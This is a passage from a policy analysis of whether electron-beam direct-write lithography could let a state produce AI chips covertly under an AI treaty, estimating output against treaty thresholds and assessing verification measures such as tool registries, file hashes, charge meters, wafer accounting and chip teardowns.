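The estimate gives every layer the same writing time, but the finest layers of an AI processor would take much longer. The FLX-1200 is specified for the 28 nm generation, whose finest wires have a half-pitch of about 45 nm, compared with 11.5 nm on TSMC's most advanced chips. By Tennant's law, the tool would write wires that fine about 900 times more slowly. If a dozen of the 60 layers were slowed that much, it would finish roughly one wafer every two years. Even if each of the dozen took only ten hours, output would fall from 3,070 dies a year to about 1,100.

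Sparse layers take less time to write, which would raise output. Via layers are sparse and make up about half the layers in a chip's wiring, but even if half of all 60 layers took no time at all, output would only double.

Nobody has publicly shown a complete leading-edge AI processor made by direct writing. Any yield figure for such a process is therefore a guess, and 50% is generous, because fabs raise yields by running many wafers and correcting what goes wrong. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) reports that by October 2024 Huawei had run tens of thousands of wafers of its main AI die at SMIC, and that yields on large chips were still rumoured to be poor. At 102 wafers a year, a direct-write line would need almost a century to run 10,000. A government could shorten the learning by borrowing a process from an existing fab, but it would still have to learn how the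 new tool's errors affect that process.

The table's figures are also for a line that is already running steadily. Wafers take about four months to pass through a large fab, according to the industry association SEMI. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months to finish after its wafer is started at SMIC. With an eight-month delay, a 1 wph tool would deliver about 1,000 dies in its first year. The 1 µA column would need more than two years to write a standard batch of 25 wafers, so its owner would have to run wafers a few at a time.

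A working die might also be much weaker than an H100. The two dies in an Ascend 950 have almost as much silicon as one H100, but Epoch AI estimates that the chip has about half the H100's performance. If a covert fab used a process like SMIC's, every figure here that counts a large die as one H100 would fall by about half.

### What a 28 nm chip can do

A government could avoid the finest layers by choosing an older process. The best-documented example is Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a 28 nm chip that the company put into its data centres in 2015. Jouppi, Young and colleagues report in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* that Google designed, built and deployed it in 15 months. The chip is smaller than 331 square millimetres, uses ordinary memory instead of HBM and is rated at 75 watts. It can perform 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

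If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, the definitions in a draft treaty published alongside a book on superintelligence, gives a way to compare that with newer chips. It uses a measure called Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × number of bits

The TPU's 92 trillion operations per second are 46 trillion multiply-and-add steps, so its TPP is 2 × 46 × 8, or 736. An H100 has a TPP of 15,840, about 21.5 times as much. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026 with the combined performance of 23 million H100s. That is about 3.9 H100s per chip, so the average chip would match about 84 of the 2015 TPUs.

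Small dies make up some of the difference. About 177 TPUs fit on a wafer, so a 1 wph tool with the same hours, layers and yield would make around 9,000 a year. Together they would have the TPP of 420 H100s, about a seventh of the tool's theoretical output if it could write H100-class dies. The 420 figure is more believable because the FLX-1200's specification covers 28 nm patterns.

However, TPP overstates the TPU's practical performance. Its memory delivers 34 gigabytes per second, roughly a hundredth of the H100's rate, and Jouppi and colleagues found that slow memory limited four of their six test applications. Replacing it with the graphics memory of the time would have tripled the speed the chip achieved in practice. A modern designer could easily make that change.

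The more serious limitation is that the 2015 TPU can only run AI models, not train them. It calculates with 8-bit whole numbers, while training generally needs floating-point arithmetic, which handles very large and very small values. Jouppi and colleagues note that a 16-bit floating-point multiplier can take up six times the area of an 8-bit one. If a redesigned TPU had a sixth as many multipliers in the same space, it would perform about 15 trillion operations per second, against 990 trillion for an H100. It would take 65 of these TPUs to match one H100, and a year's output from the 1 wph tool would match about 140 H100s. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, since floating-point adders also take up extra area.

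Software for such chips would be another burden. Thousands of weak processors have to exchange far more data than a few strong ones to do the same work, and they would spend much of their time waiting for data.

### What direct writing doesn't replace

A covert fab would still need equipment for every step except exposure. Those steps include etching, implantation and deposition, and *AI/ML Algorithms and Applications in VLSI Design and Technology* (2022) also lists preparing the wafer, growing crystal layers on it, oxidising it and diffusing atoms into it. The fab would also need metrology tools to measure line widths and overlay and to find defects. Article II counts most of this equipment, along with machines for testing and packaging, as AI chip manufacturing equipment.

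SEMI describes a fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month with more than 5,000 pieces of equipment, or about 240 wafers a year for each machine. A line making 102 wafers a year would leave nearly all of its equipment's capacity unused, but it would still need at least one working machine of every type, as well as staff, gases, chemicals and a clean room. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala estimate that Huawei's network of fabs spent $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024. A covert line could be far smaller, but it would still need etching and deposition machines, which accounted for part of that spending.

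The simplest solution would be to put the direct-write tool inside an existing fab and use the fab's other machines at quiet times. A plant that processes thousands of wafers every month could easily fit in another hundred a year. But most fabs with suitable equipment also have scanners, and making a secret mask set would take them much less writing time than writing directly on each wafer.

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits large producers more than small ones. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that China obtained 13 million HBM stacks from abroad, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. That is eight stacks per chip, or four for each of its two logic dies. At the same ratio, 3,070 dies would need about 12,000 stacks, 0.1% of China's purchases. The dies from a tool as fast as a scanner would need 2.5 million stacks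 a year, more than the 2 million that the same paper forecast CXMT, China's main memory maker, would produce in 2026.

A producer can also do without HBM and accept slower chips. One version of the Ascend 950 probably uses cheaper memory similar to that in phones, and Huawei reportedly planned to ship 750,000 of them in 2026.

Finally, someone has to package the dies. Joining a processor to its HBM takes thousands of fine connections, and a fault at this stage can waste both good dies and expensive memory. A laboratory-scale packaging line might be enough for a few thousand processors a year. This step would be easier for China than for most countries because its packaging companies have decades of experience.

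### China's output with ordinary scanners

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the combined performance of 880,000 H100s. About 430,000 of the chips are 910Cs, and TSMC reportedly made many of the dies for that model before Huawei's supply ran out. The other 1.07 million are Ascend 950s, whose dies should come mostly from SMIC's DUV scanners in China. At half an H100 each, the 950s add up to about 540,000 H100-equivalents.

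These totals could be wrong by a factor of two. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* puts Huawei's target at up to 1.6 million dies, including some already in stock. At two dies per chip, that would be 800,000 chips, about half of Epoch AI's estimate.

Direct writing couldn't come close to either figure without far more machines than the two Mapper assembled. Matching 540,000 H100-equivalents would take about 180 tools, each writing one wafer per hour, even if every good die performed like an H100. It would take nearly 300 if the tools wrote the Ascend 950's own dies at the same 50% yield.

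Fedasiuk and Torres calculate that Chinese companies bought close to 90 immersion scanners from ASML in 2024, each able to print at least 275 wafers per hour. With 80 exposures per wafer, the same formula gives about 630,000 large dies a year for one scanner, as many as 200 direct-write tools would make at 1 wafer per hour. Extra exposures for the finest layers might halve that. Fedasiuk and Torres say the 90 machines could support several million 7 nm wafers a year, which is rather high, since their own figures give 2.7 million if the scanners never stop and fewer than 2 million after their allowance for repeated exposures.

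SMIC's actual capacity is smaller still, because a fab needs much more than scanners. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues forecast 60,000 wafers a month for its most advanced processes in 2026, or 720,000 a year. They expected a single-digit percentage of that capacity to be enough for more than a million Ascend dies, and saw HBM as the main limit on Huawei's production. China is therefore not short of lithography, and direct writing would not increase its supply of HBM, so the only advantage of direct writing there would be secrecy.

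### Treaty thresholds

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has published the draft treaty with the lowest limits. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), states would have to move any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Under Article II, chips in different buildings count as one cluster if they are networked to work on a task together, so a government couldn't lawfully avoid the limit by spreading them out.

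A single directly written wafer could exceed this limit. It would hold an estimated 30 good dies, almost twice the limit if each performs like an H100. Even the 1 µA column could write all 60 layers of that wafer in about five weeks. Reaching the limit with the 2015 TPU would take 344 chips, or four wafers. Google put four TPUs in each server, so these chips would fill 86 servers and draw about 33 kilowatts when busy.

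The 16-chip limit applies to clusters, but MIRI's draft agreement has stricter rules for production. Chip plants would have to shut down or have their operations and output monitored, so undeclared production would break the agreement before anyone connected the chips. The draft would also restrict research into ways of making AI chips, which could cover work on faster direct-write tools.

MIRI's draft would also require developers to report any training run above 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP), and would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The table shows how long a cluster would take to reach the 10²⁴ limit, and to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, which GPT-4 was the first model to pass. The times are calculated for chips working at half their peak speed, which a covert operator might not manage.

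| Cluster | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 4 years | 40 years |
| 310 H100s, a year's output at 9.8 hours per wafer-layer | 11 weeks | 2 years |
| 3,070 H100s, a year's output at 1 wph | 8 days | 11 weeks |

On these figures, the chips made in a year with one tool that writes one wafer per hour could train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in less than three months. About 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, so this would not give a government the lead in AI. But a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would be ten times the limit in MIRI's draft.

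### Frontier training

Epoch AI's data show that the largest AI data centre in May 2026 was Meta's Prometheus site, with 760,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch projected that SpaceX's Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million in July. The capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The final table compares a year's output from direct writing with the 16-chip limit and with a cluster of 1.1 million H100-equivalents, again counting each large die as one H100.

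| A year's output from | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the 16-chip limit | Share of a 1.1 million cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool at 9.8 hours per wafer-layer | 310 | 20 | 0.03% |
| One tool at 1 wph, making 2015 TPUs | 420 | 26 | 0.04% |
| One tool at 1 wph | 3,070 | 190 | 0.3% |
| 100 tools at 1 wph | 307,000 | 19,000 | 28% |
| One tool at 200 wph | 613,000 | 38,000 | 56% |

One tool writing 1 wafer per hour would need about 360 years to fill the largest cluster. On Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, Nvidia's suppliers produce as much computing power in 70 minutes as that tool would in a year. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, so stockpiling them wouldn't change this much. In four years, the tool would make the equivalent of about 12,000 H100s, while the largest legal clusters would grow more than a hundredfold if they kept doubling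 every seven months.

A treaty that allowed frontier training and only tracked who was doing it could therefore ignore direct writing at present speeds, but a ban on frontier training would have to address it because a covert cluster would no longer have to compete with a million H100s. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that a state breaking such a ban would probably train secretly across many small sites, so inspectors might have to watch data centres with as few as 5,000 chips. One tool writing one wafer per hour could make enough chips for a site of that size in about 20 months, and ten tools could do so in about two months.

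## What a registry would have to monitor besides masks

To detect direct writing, inspectors would have to find the tool, follow the wafers or examine the finished chips. Researchers have proposed some of these checks for ordinary fabs under AI treaties, and several would also detect direct writing.

### What existing proposals would catch

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) considers how a country might make AI chips in secret. A declared fab could report fewer chips than it makes, or hide extra chipmaking machines among its declared ones. The country could also hide a whole fab. To find hidden machines, Baker suggests searching the fab, checking its layout for secret rooms and monitoring what enters and leaves. To find a hidden fab, inspectors could use satellite images and suppliers' sales records, then demand a "challenge inspection" of any site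 they suspect.

None of these checks involves masks, so they would work against direct writing as long as inspectors recognised the tool. That could be difficult because fabs already use electron beams to inspect and measure wafers, and those machines also have a vacuum chamber, an electron column and a moving stage. Inspectors could mistake a direct-write tool for one of these machines unless an expert looked at how it switches its beam and where it gets its data.

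Inspectors at a facility's gates would probably catch an electron-beam tool more easily than the chips it makes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft, cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a precedent. Under that treaty, inspectors could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle leaving a former missile plant that was large enough to carry a missile. Wafers are much easier to smuggle than missiles. A tool writing one wafer per hour could finish about a hundred in a year, weighing about 13 kg in total.

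Article VI of MIRI's draft treaty covers AI chips from the production of logic chips and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), through testing, packaging and assembly, to their arrival at a declared data centre. A plant that inspectors can't monitor has to stop making AI chips. Member countries may trade chips fairly freely, but the treaty's executive council must approve by consensus any transfer of equipment for making AI chips, because a machine can keep producing chips for years. The rule also applies to sales within a country, which don't appear in export-licence records.

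The notes to Article VI suggest first monitoring HBM, logic dies, the later production steps and EUV scanners. Tracking EUV scanners wouldn't reveal direct writing. Tracking HBM and packaging might, although a small producer would need little or no HBM.

Scher and Thiergart propose cameras in fabs, interviews with employees, audits of inventories and a register of key suppliers. They think inspections could start within a year if political support is strong, although they have low confidence in most of their time estimates. They expect that tracking critical equipment such as EUV scanners could prevent covert production for years, unless another way of making chips becomes practical. Direct writing could become such an alternative, at least for small quantities.

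*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside AI chips, and two use monitoring devices attached to them. The others are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. A country making its own chips in secret could leave out the security features and wouldn't attach the devices, so inspectors would depend mostly on information from people.

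Direct writing would reduce the number of people who know about a change to a chip. According to a hardware specialist whom Baker and colleagues interviewed, changing a chip's mask normally requires several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail, so many employees hear of it. A fab that wrote the change with an electron beam wouldn't need the mask shop's staff, but it would still need engineers to design, align, etch, test and package the chips.

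| Check in an existing proposal | Would it reveal direct writing? |
|---|---|
| Tracking EUV scanners | No |
| Security features inside chips | No, because a secret producer could omit them |
| Tracking HBM and packaging | Sometimes, but small quantities could escape |
| Searching declared fabs for hidden machines | Yes, if inspectors recognise the tool |
| Monitoring a fab's gates | Possibly, when the tool or its parts arrive |
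| Approving every equipment transfer | Yes for purchased tools, no for home-made ones |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Yes, if someone reveals it |

Many proposals lack the checks that would help most. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare in *How to Catch a GPU*, six would track chip production, but only three include fab inspections and only two control exports of fab equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten also consider a covert fab for frontier AI chips infeasible today, because such a plant is too large and complex. That judgement is reasonable for a new plant, but it doesn't rule out a direct-write tool inside an existing one.

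Fab controls are expected to weaken as treaties restrict smaller amounts of computing power, but hidden data centres would become hard to find sooner. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. A tool that processes one wafer per hour would produce about 3,000 large dies a year on favourable assumptions, far too few to need a data centre of that size. Inspectors therefore have good reason to look for the production line instead of waiting to detect the data centre.

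### Declaring direct-write tools and mask writers

The cheapest addition to a registry is a list of every direct-write tool and mask writer, with its owner, location, beam current and resolution. Possessing an undeclared tool would then break the treaty, so inspectors who found one wouldn't have to prove what it had written. The list should include mask writers because they can make secret masks. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat takes the route least likely to be detected. Strict rules for direct writing would achieve little if mask writers were easier to misuse.

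This list would reveal few secrets. A chipmaker might want to hide from its rivals that it was experimenting with direct writing, but the inspectorate could keep the entries confidential. Countries have disclosed far more sensitive locations. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

Electron-beam writers are common in universities, and a laboratory can even turn an electron microscope into a simple one, so requiring all of them to be declared would burden thousands of researchers who pose no threat. A threshold based on beam current would exempt the slowest machines. On the assumptions used for the output estimates, a 1 µA column could make about 310 good dies a year, so a tool limited to 0.05 µA could make about 16, the size of the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored.

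The threshold would still include many laboratories, because research machines can often exceed 0.05 µA when they write coarser patterns. Owners could also stay below it and still raise output by using a more sensitive resist or several exempt tools together. Inspectors could therefore set different duties for different owners. A university without the equipment to finish a 300 mm wafer might only have to file a yearly form, while a fab with the same tool would have to accept visits.

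*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar approach to checking chips for tampering. It finds that no single technique gives enough protection, so it proposes combining several and applying the strictest to the most critical products.

A threshold based on beam current doesn't work for machines that write with light. For those, the registry could use the area a tool can write per hour at a given resolution. The registry would also need to track old equipment. Mapper no longer exists, but the two machines it assembled should still have entries, and inspectors should watch when an owner scraps such a tool. Baker warns that a country could report a chipmaking machine as destroyed and keep it.

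### Registering pattern files

A registry could also list the pattern files that direct-write tools use. Each file's owner would deposit a hash, a short code calculated from the file. Moving a single wire in the design changes the hash. A direct-write tool could calculate the hash of each file it received and record any that didn't match a registered design. This would catch a fab that registered one design and loaded another.

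The chip industry has its own reasons to want such records, mainly to prevent counterfeits and hidden circuits. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* describes using hashes and digital signatures to link design files, manufacturing records and finished silicon, so that substituting a part would break the link.

A hash reveals almost nothing confidential because nobody can reconstruct the design from it. For the same reason, it reveals no more about a chip's purpose than a mask's serial number does, so someone still has to examine the confidential pattern to determine what the chip is for.

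Baker and colleagues propose a way to examine secret AI models that could also work for chip patterns. Inspectors supply and operate a computer, while the inspected country controls the room around it and limits what information can leave. Software on the computer could look for large arrays of multipliers or connections for HBM, and report only whether the design complies. The inspected country would still have to trust that the room had no leaks.

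Checking the file against a registry would be difficult in practice because the file changes before it reaches the beams. Software alters the shapes to compensate for blur, and the tool then adjusts them to fit each distorted wafer, so the final signals would have a different hash for every wafer even when the design was the same. The registry would have to record an earlier version, and inspectors would have to trust the software that processed it afterward. Chip identity codes raise the same problem on a smaller scale. To allow for them, a registered design would need a marked area where the pattern could vary and a ban on changes elsewhere.

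File records are also easier to falsify than plates. An operator can delete a log or feed the tool from a second computer. Depositing hashes with the inspectorate stops the owner from changing a design later and pretending it was always that way, but it doesn't help if the tool's record is false from the start. To detect that, inspectors need something physical to compare with the files.

### Measuring what each tool writes

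The electric charge that reaches the wafers is a good candidate for monitoring. By the write-time formula, charge equals dose times written area, so a sealed meter on a direct-write tool would show roughly how much area the tool had written without revealing the pattern itself. The table assumes a dose of 100 µC/cm² and gives the total charge in coulombs (C).

| Job | Good dies affected | Charge |
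|---|---|---|
| Identity codes covering 0.1% of 1,000 wafers | 30,000 | 0.07 C |
| A via layer covering 1% of 1,000 wafers | 30,000 | 0.7 C |
| 60 half-covered layers on 100 wafers | 3,000 | 212 C |

A fab that declared a tool for identity codes but wrote whole chips with it would use thousands of times more charge than the codes require. The charge meter would be much less useful against a fab that customised one layer. Altering 30,000 chips with a sparse via layer takes about a three-hundredth of the charge needed to write 3,000 chips completely, and a fab could hide that among ordinary prototypes on a busy tool.

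The meter would have to sit close to the wafer. Machines like Mapper's and IMS's block unneeded beams partway down the column, so the current at the source is a poor measure of how much pattern they write. For mask writers, counting blanks and finished plates is more useful than measuring the charge.

Inspectors would also want a log of each wafer's identity, the file's hash and the time of writing. Tamper-evident equipment would leave a trace for inspectors to find if an owner interfered with these records, though it couldn't prevent the interference. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, already uses such equipment on a large scale. MIRI's draft quotes the agency's figures of over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals.

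A chipmaker would reasonably worry that a foreign device in its most sensitive machine was built for spying. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple, open design, keep the devices off the internet and take apart a random sample of them. Their proposal is for data centres, but a charge meter is simpler than most of the devices they discuss. Neither a meter nor a log helps with a tool that inspectors don't know about.

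### Matching wafers with exposures

Wafer accounting can reveal an undeclared tool through gaps in the records of declared ones. If a process has 80 patterned layers, the records of declared scanners and direct-write tools should show 80 exposures for every finished wafer. A wafer with only 79 recorded exposures needs an explanation, and one with none almost certainly came from a hidden production line.

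Fab-wide totals would be nearly useless to a registry. A plant that starts 10,000 wafers a month makes about 9.6 million exposures a year. If it wrote one layer directly on 1,000 wafers, that total would fall by about 0.01%. A hundred wafers written entirely with electron beams would be less than 0.1% of the plant's annual starts. If the plant normally scrapped 1% of its wafers, it could report those hundred as scrap.

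Inspectors would have to account for each wafer separately. Existing records would make this easier, because wafers normally carry identity marks and a fab's software already tracks them from machine to machine. Inspectors would also have to check the scrapped wafers, since one reported as broken could have been moved to another building.

A careful fab could defeat a simple count of exposures. Fabs routinely strip the resist from a badly exposed wafer and try again. A cheating fab could expose the wafer from the registered mask, strip the resist before etching, apply a fresh coat and write a different pattern. The scanner's record would look normal. The coating machine's records would show the extra coat, so a registry would have to track coating and etching as well as exposure. Inspectors could then look for wafers that one fab reworked unusually often at the same layer.

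This addition would probably intrude on a fab's confidentiality more than any of the others. Wafer records show a fab's output, scrap and much of its process, which would be very useful to a competitor. Ilhan and colleagues recommend neutral third-party verifiers and privacy-protecting ways to share data. An automated check that reported only wafers with unexplained gaps in their records would fit that approach, though inspectors would need fuller records to investigate the gaps.

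Records could continue after the wafer leaves the fab. Semiconductor Engineering's *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain* describes a chain of signed digital certificates, with a new one, referring to the last, each time a wafer is cut into dies, a die is packaged or a package is mounted on a circuit board. A secret producer wouldn't join the scheme, but an AI chip found in a data centre without certificates would then be suspicious. The industry is far from that point. Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market* calls the use of existing traceability standards "spotty, at best".

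Inspectors would have no production records to check at an undeclared fab. They could monitor sales of blank wafers, one of the inputs that *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests restricting, but a hundred wafers is only four standard batches. An ordinary fab uses many blanks for testing and could easily supply that number.

### Checking finished chips

The most direct check is to compare a chip with its registered design. This check doesn't depend on whether a scanner or an electron beam caused a discrepancy, so it could catch chips partly written by electron beam that every mask inspection would miss.

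Inspectors can begin with ordinary electrical tests. If a fab secretly connected a registered chip's idle cores, for example, tests would show the chip performing far better than its registration allowed. Scher and Thiergart propose reviewing designs and testing a few randomly chosen chips, mainly to check that makers haven't weakened built-in controls. Testing reveals relatively little about the design, but it can miss a circuit that stays off until it receives a secret command.

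A complete check requires taking the chip apart. A laboratory removes one layer at a time, photographs each with an electron microscope and rebuilds the pattern. Software compares the result with the registered file, allowing for the normal rounding and unevenness of real features. Baker and colleagues suggest using a separate copy of the chip for each layer, so that a laboratory could scan all the layers at once. A hundred H100s at about $30,000 each would cost about $3 million. Inspectors could save most of that by taking bare dies from the fab, or by scanning only the layers and areas where a change would matter.

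Sampling works if altered chips make up a reasonable share of the total. If 1,000 of the 120,000 wafers the fab starts each year carry an altered layer, inspectors would need to examine about 360 chips, each from a randomly chosen wafer, for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. This assumes they always recognise an altered chip. Testing that many chips electrically is easy, but taking them apart would be a large project.

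The calculation also assumes that the altered wafers are available for sampling. A cheating fab would send them elsewhere and offer inspectors only unaltered ones, so chip checks depend on good wafer accounting. Inspectors would have to choose wafers during production, before the fab could separate the altered ones, and also test chips they found in data centres.

Comparing layouts exposes a lot of confidential information, because the laboratory needs both the registered design and a detailed picture of the chip. It could do the work in a secured room like the one for pattern files. According to Baker and colleagues, matching a scanned chip to the code that describes its circuits is an unsolved research problem. Matching the scan to a registered layout should be easier, since both show the same shapes.

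### Tools that a country builds for itself

Declarations work best for tools that someone sells. Russia has built its own direct-write tool in Zelenograd's civilian chip industry, and a country could do the same in a military laboratory and never declare it. No meter, file hash or wafer record would cover that tool. This is the most serious objection to the whole approach, because the countries most likely to cheat also have the most reason to develop such a tool.

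Such a tool would still need a fab around it. If the country put it in a declared fab, searches, wafer accounts and chip checks could all reveal it. If it built a separate line, it would have to acquire all the other chipmaking equipment too, and inspectors monitoring those sales might notice. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking chipmaking equipment would strengthen fab controls as treaty limits fall. To cover direct writing, the tracked equipment would have to include parts such as precision stages and the chips that switch thousands of beams.

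A secret project also needs skilled people. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI, chip design or fabrication, few enough for an inspectorate to notice when a group of them disappears from public work. Mapper's engineers took about 15 years to build a complete machine, and a similar project that took as long would give colleagues and intelligence agencies plenty of time to learn of it.

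That protection may weaken. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce how many people work on AI development, leaving fewer who might report a violation. The same could happen in chipmaking. Scher and Thiergart worry particularly that highly capable AI systems might help a country develop other ways to produce chips. A small team might later be able to develop a direct-write tool in much less time than the 15 years it now takes a large one.

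### Iraq's electromagnetic uranium plants

Iraq tried to make bomb material by electromagnetic separation, a slow method that most experts considered obsolete. It turns uranium into a beam of charged atoms and bends the beam with a powerful magnet. Uranium-235, the lighter form needed for a bomb, follows a tighter curve than uranium-238, so the two land in different collectors. The United States used the method for the Hiroshima bomb, then stopped using it for large-scale enrichment because gaseous diffusion was cheaper.

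Iraq could make much of the equipment itself, using published designs and goods that attracted little attention from export officials. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors mostly visited the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared, and they missed the electromagnetic programme. After the Gulf War, inspectors photographed trucks carrying large magnet parts away from a military site. Iraq admitted the programme in July 1991. By then it had produced only small amounts of low-enriched uranium, far too little for a bomb.

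Direct-write lithography is fairly similar to the electromagnetic uranium enrichment that Iraq hid from the IAEA. Both use a beam of charged particles, and limited beam current makes both slow. Commercial producers rejected both because of cost, which matters much less to a government that can't use the normal method openly. A registry that covered only masks would repeat the IAEA's mistake of concentrating on what a country had declared.

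Baker writes that Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and that the shock led governments to strengthen the system greatly. Newer agreements make it much easier for inspectors to visit undeclared sites, but inspectors still need to know where to look. The IAEA investigated secret nuclear facilities in four countries, and it learned of those in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely through intelligence agencies. In the fourth, Iraq, the UN Security Council had given inspectors exceptional powers after the country's military defeat. An AI treaty couldn't count on such powers and would probably depend on intelligence too.

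The comparison fails in several ways that favour inspectors. Electromagnetic separation produced material for a bomb in 1945, whereas direct writing has no comparable success on public record. Separation was also the most difficult part of making a uranium bomb, while a direct-write tool replaces only one of the many kinds of machine in a fab. Enriched uranium stays usable for centuries, so even a slow plant eventually produces enough, but AI chips become outdated within a few years. A country also has to run thousands of these chips together, using power and cooling that someone may notice.

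Direct writing would be harder to find in one respect. Iraq's method needed huge magnets, large buildings and a heavy electricity supply, all outside the sites that inspectors usually visited. A direct-write tool could stand in a declared fab among thousands of legitimate machines, and checking every machine in a fab takes much more expertise than spotting a magnet on a truck.
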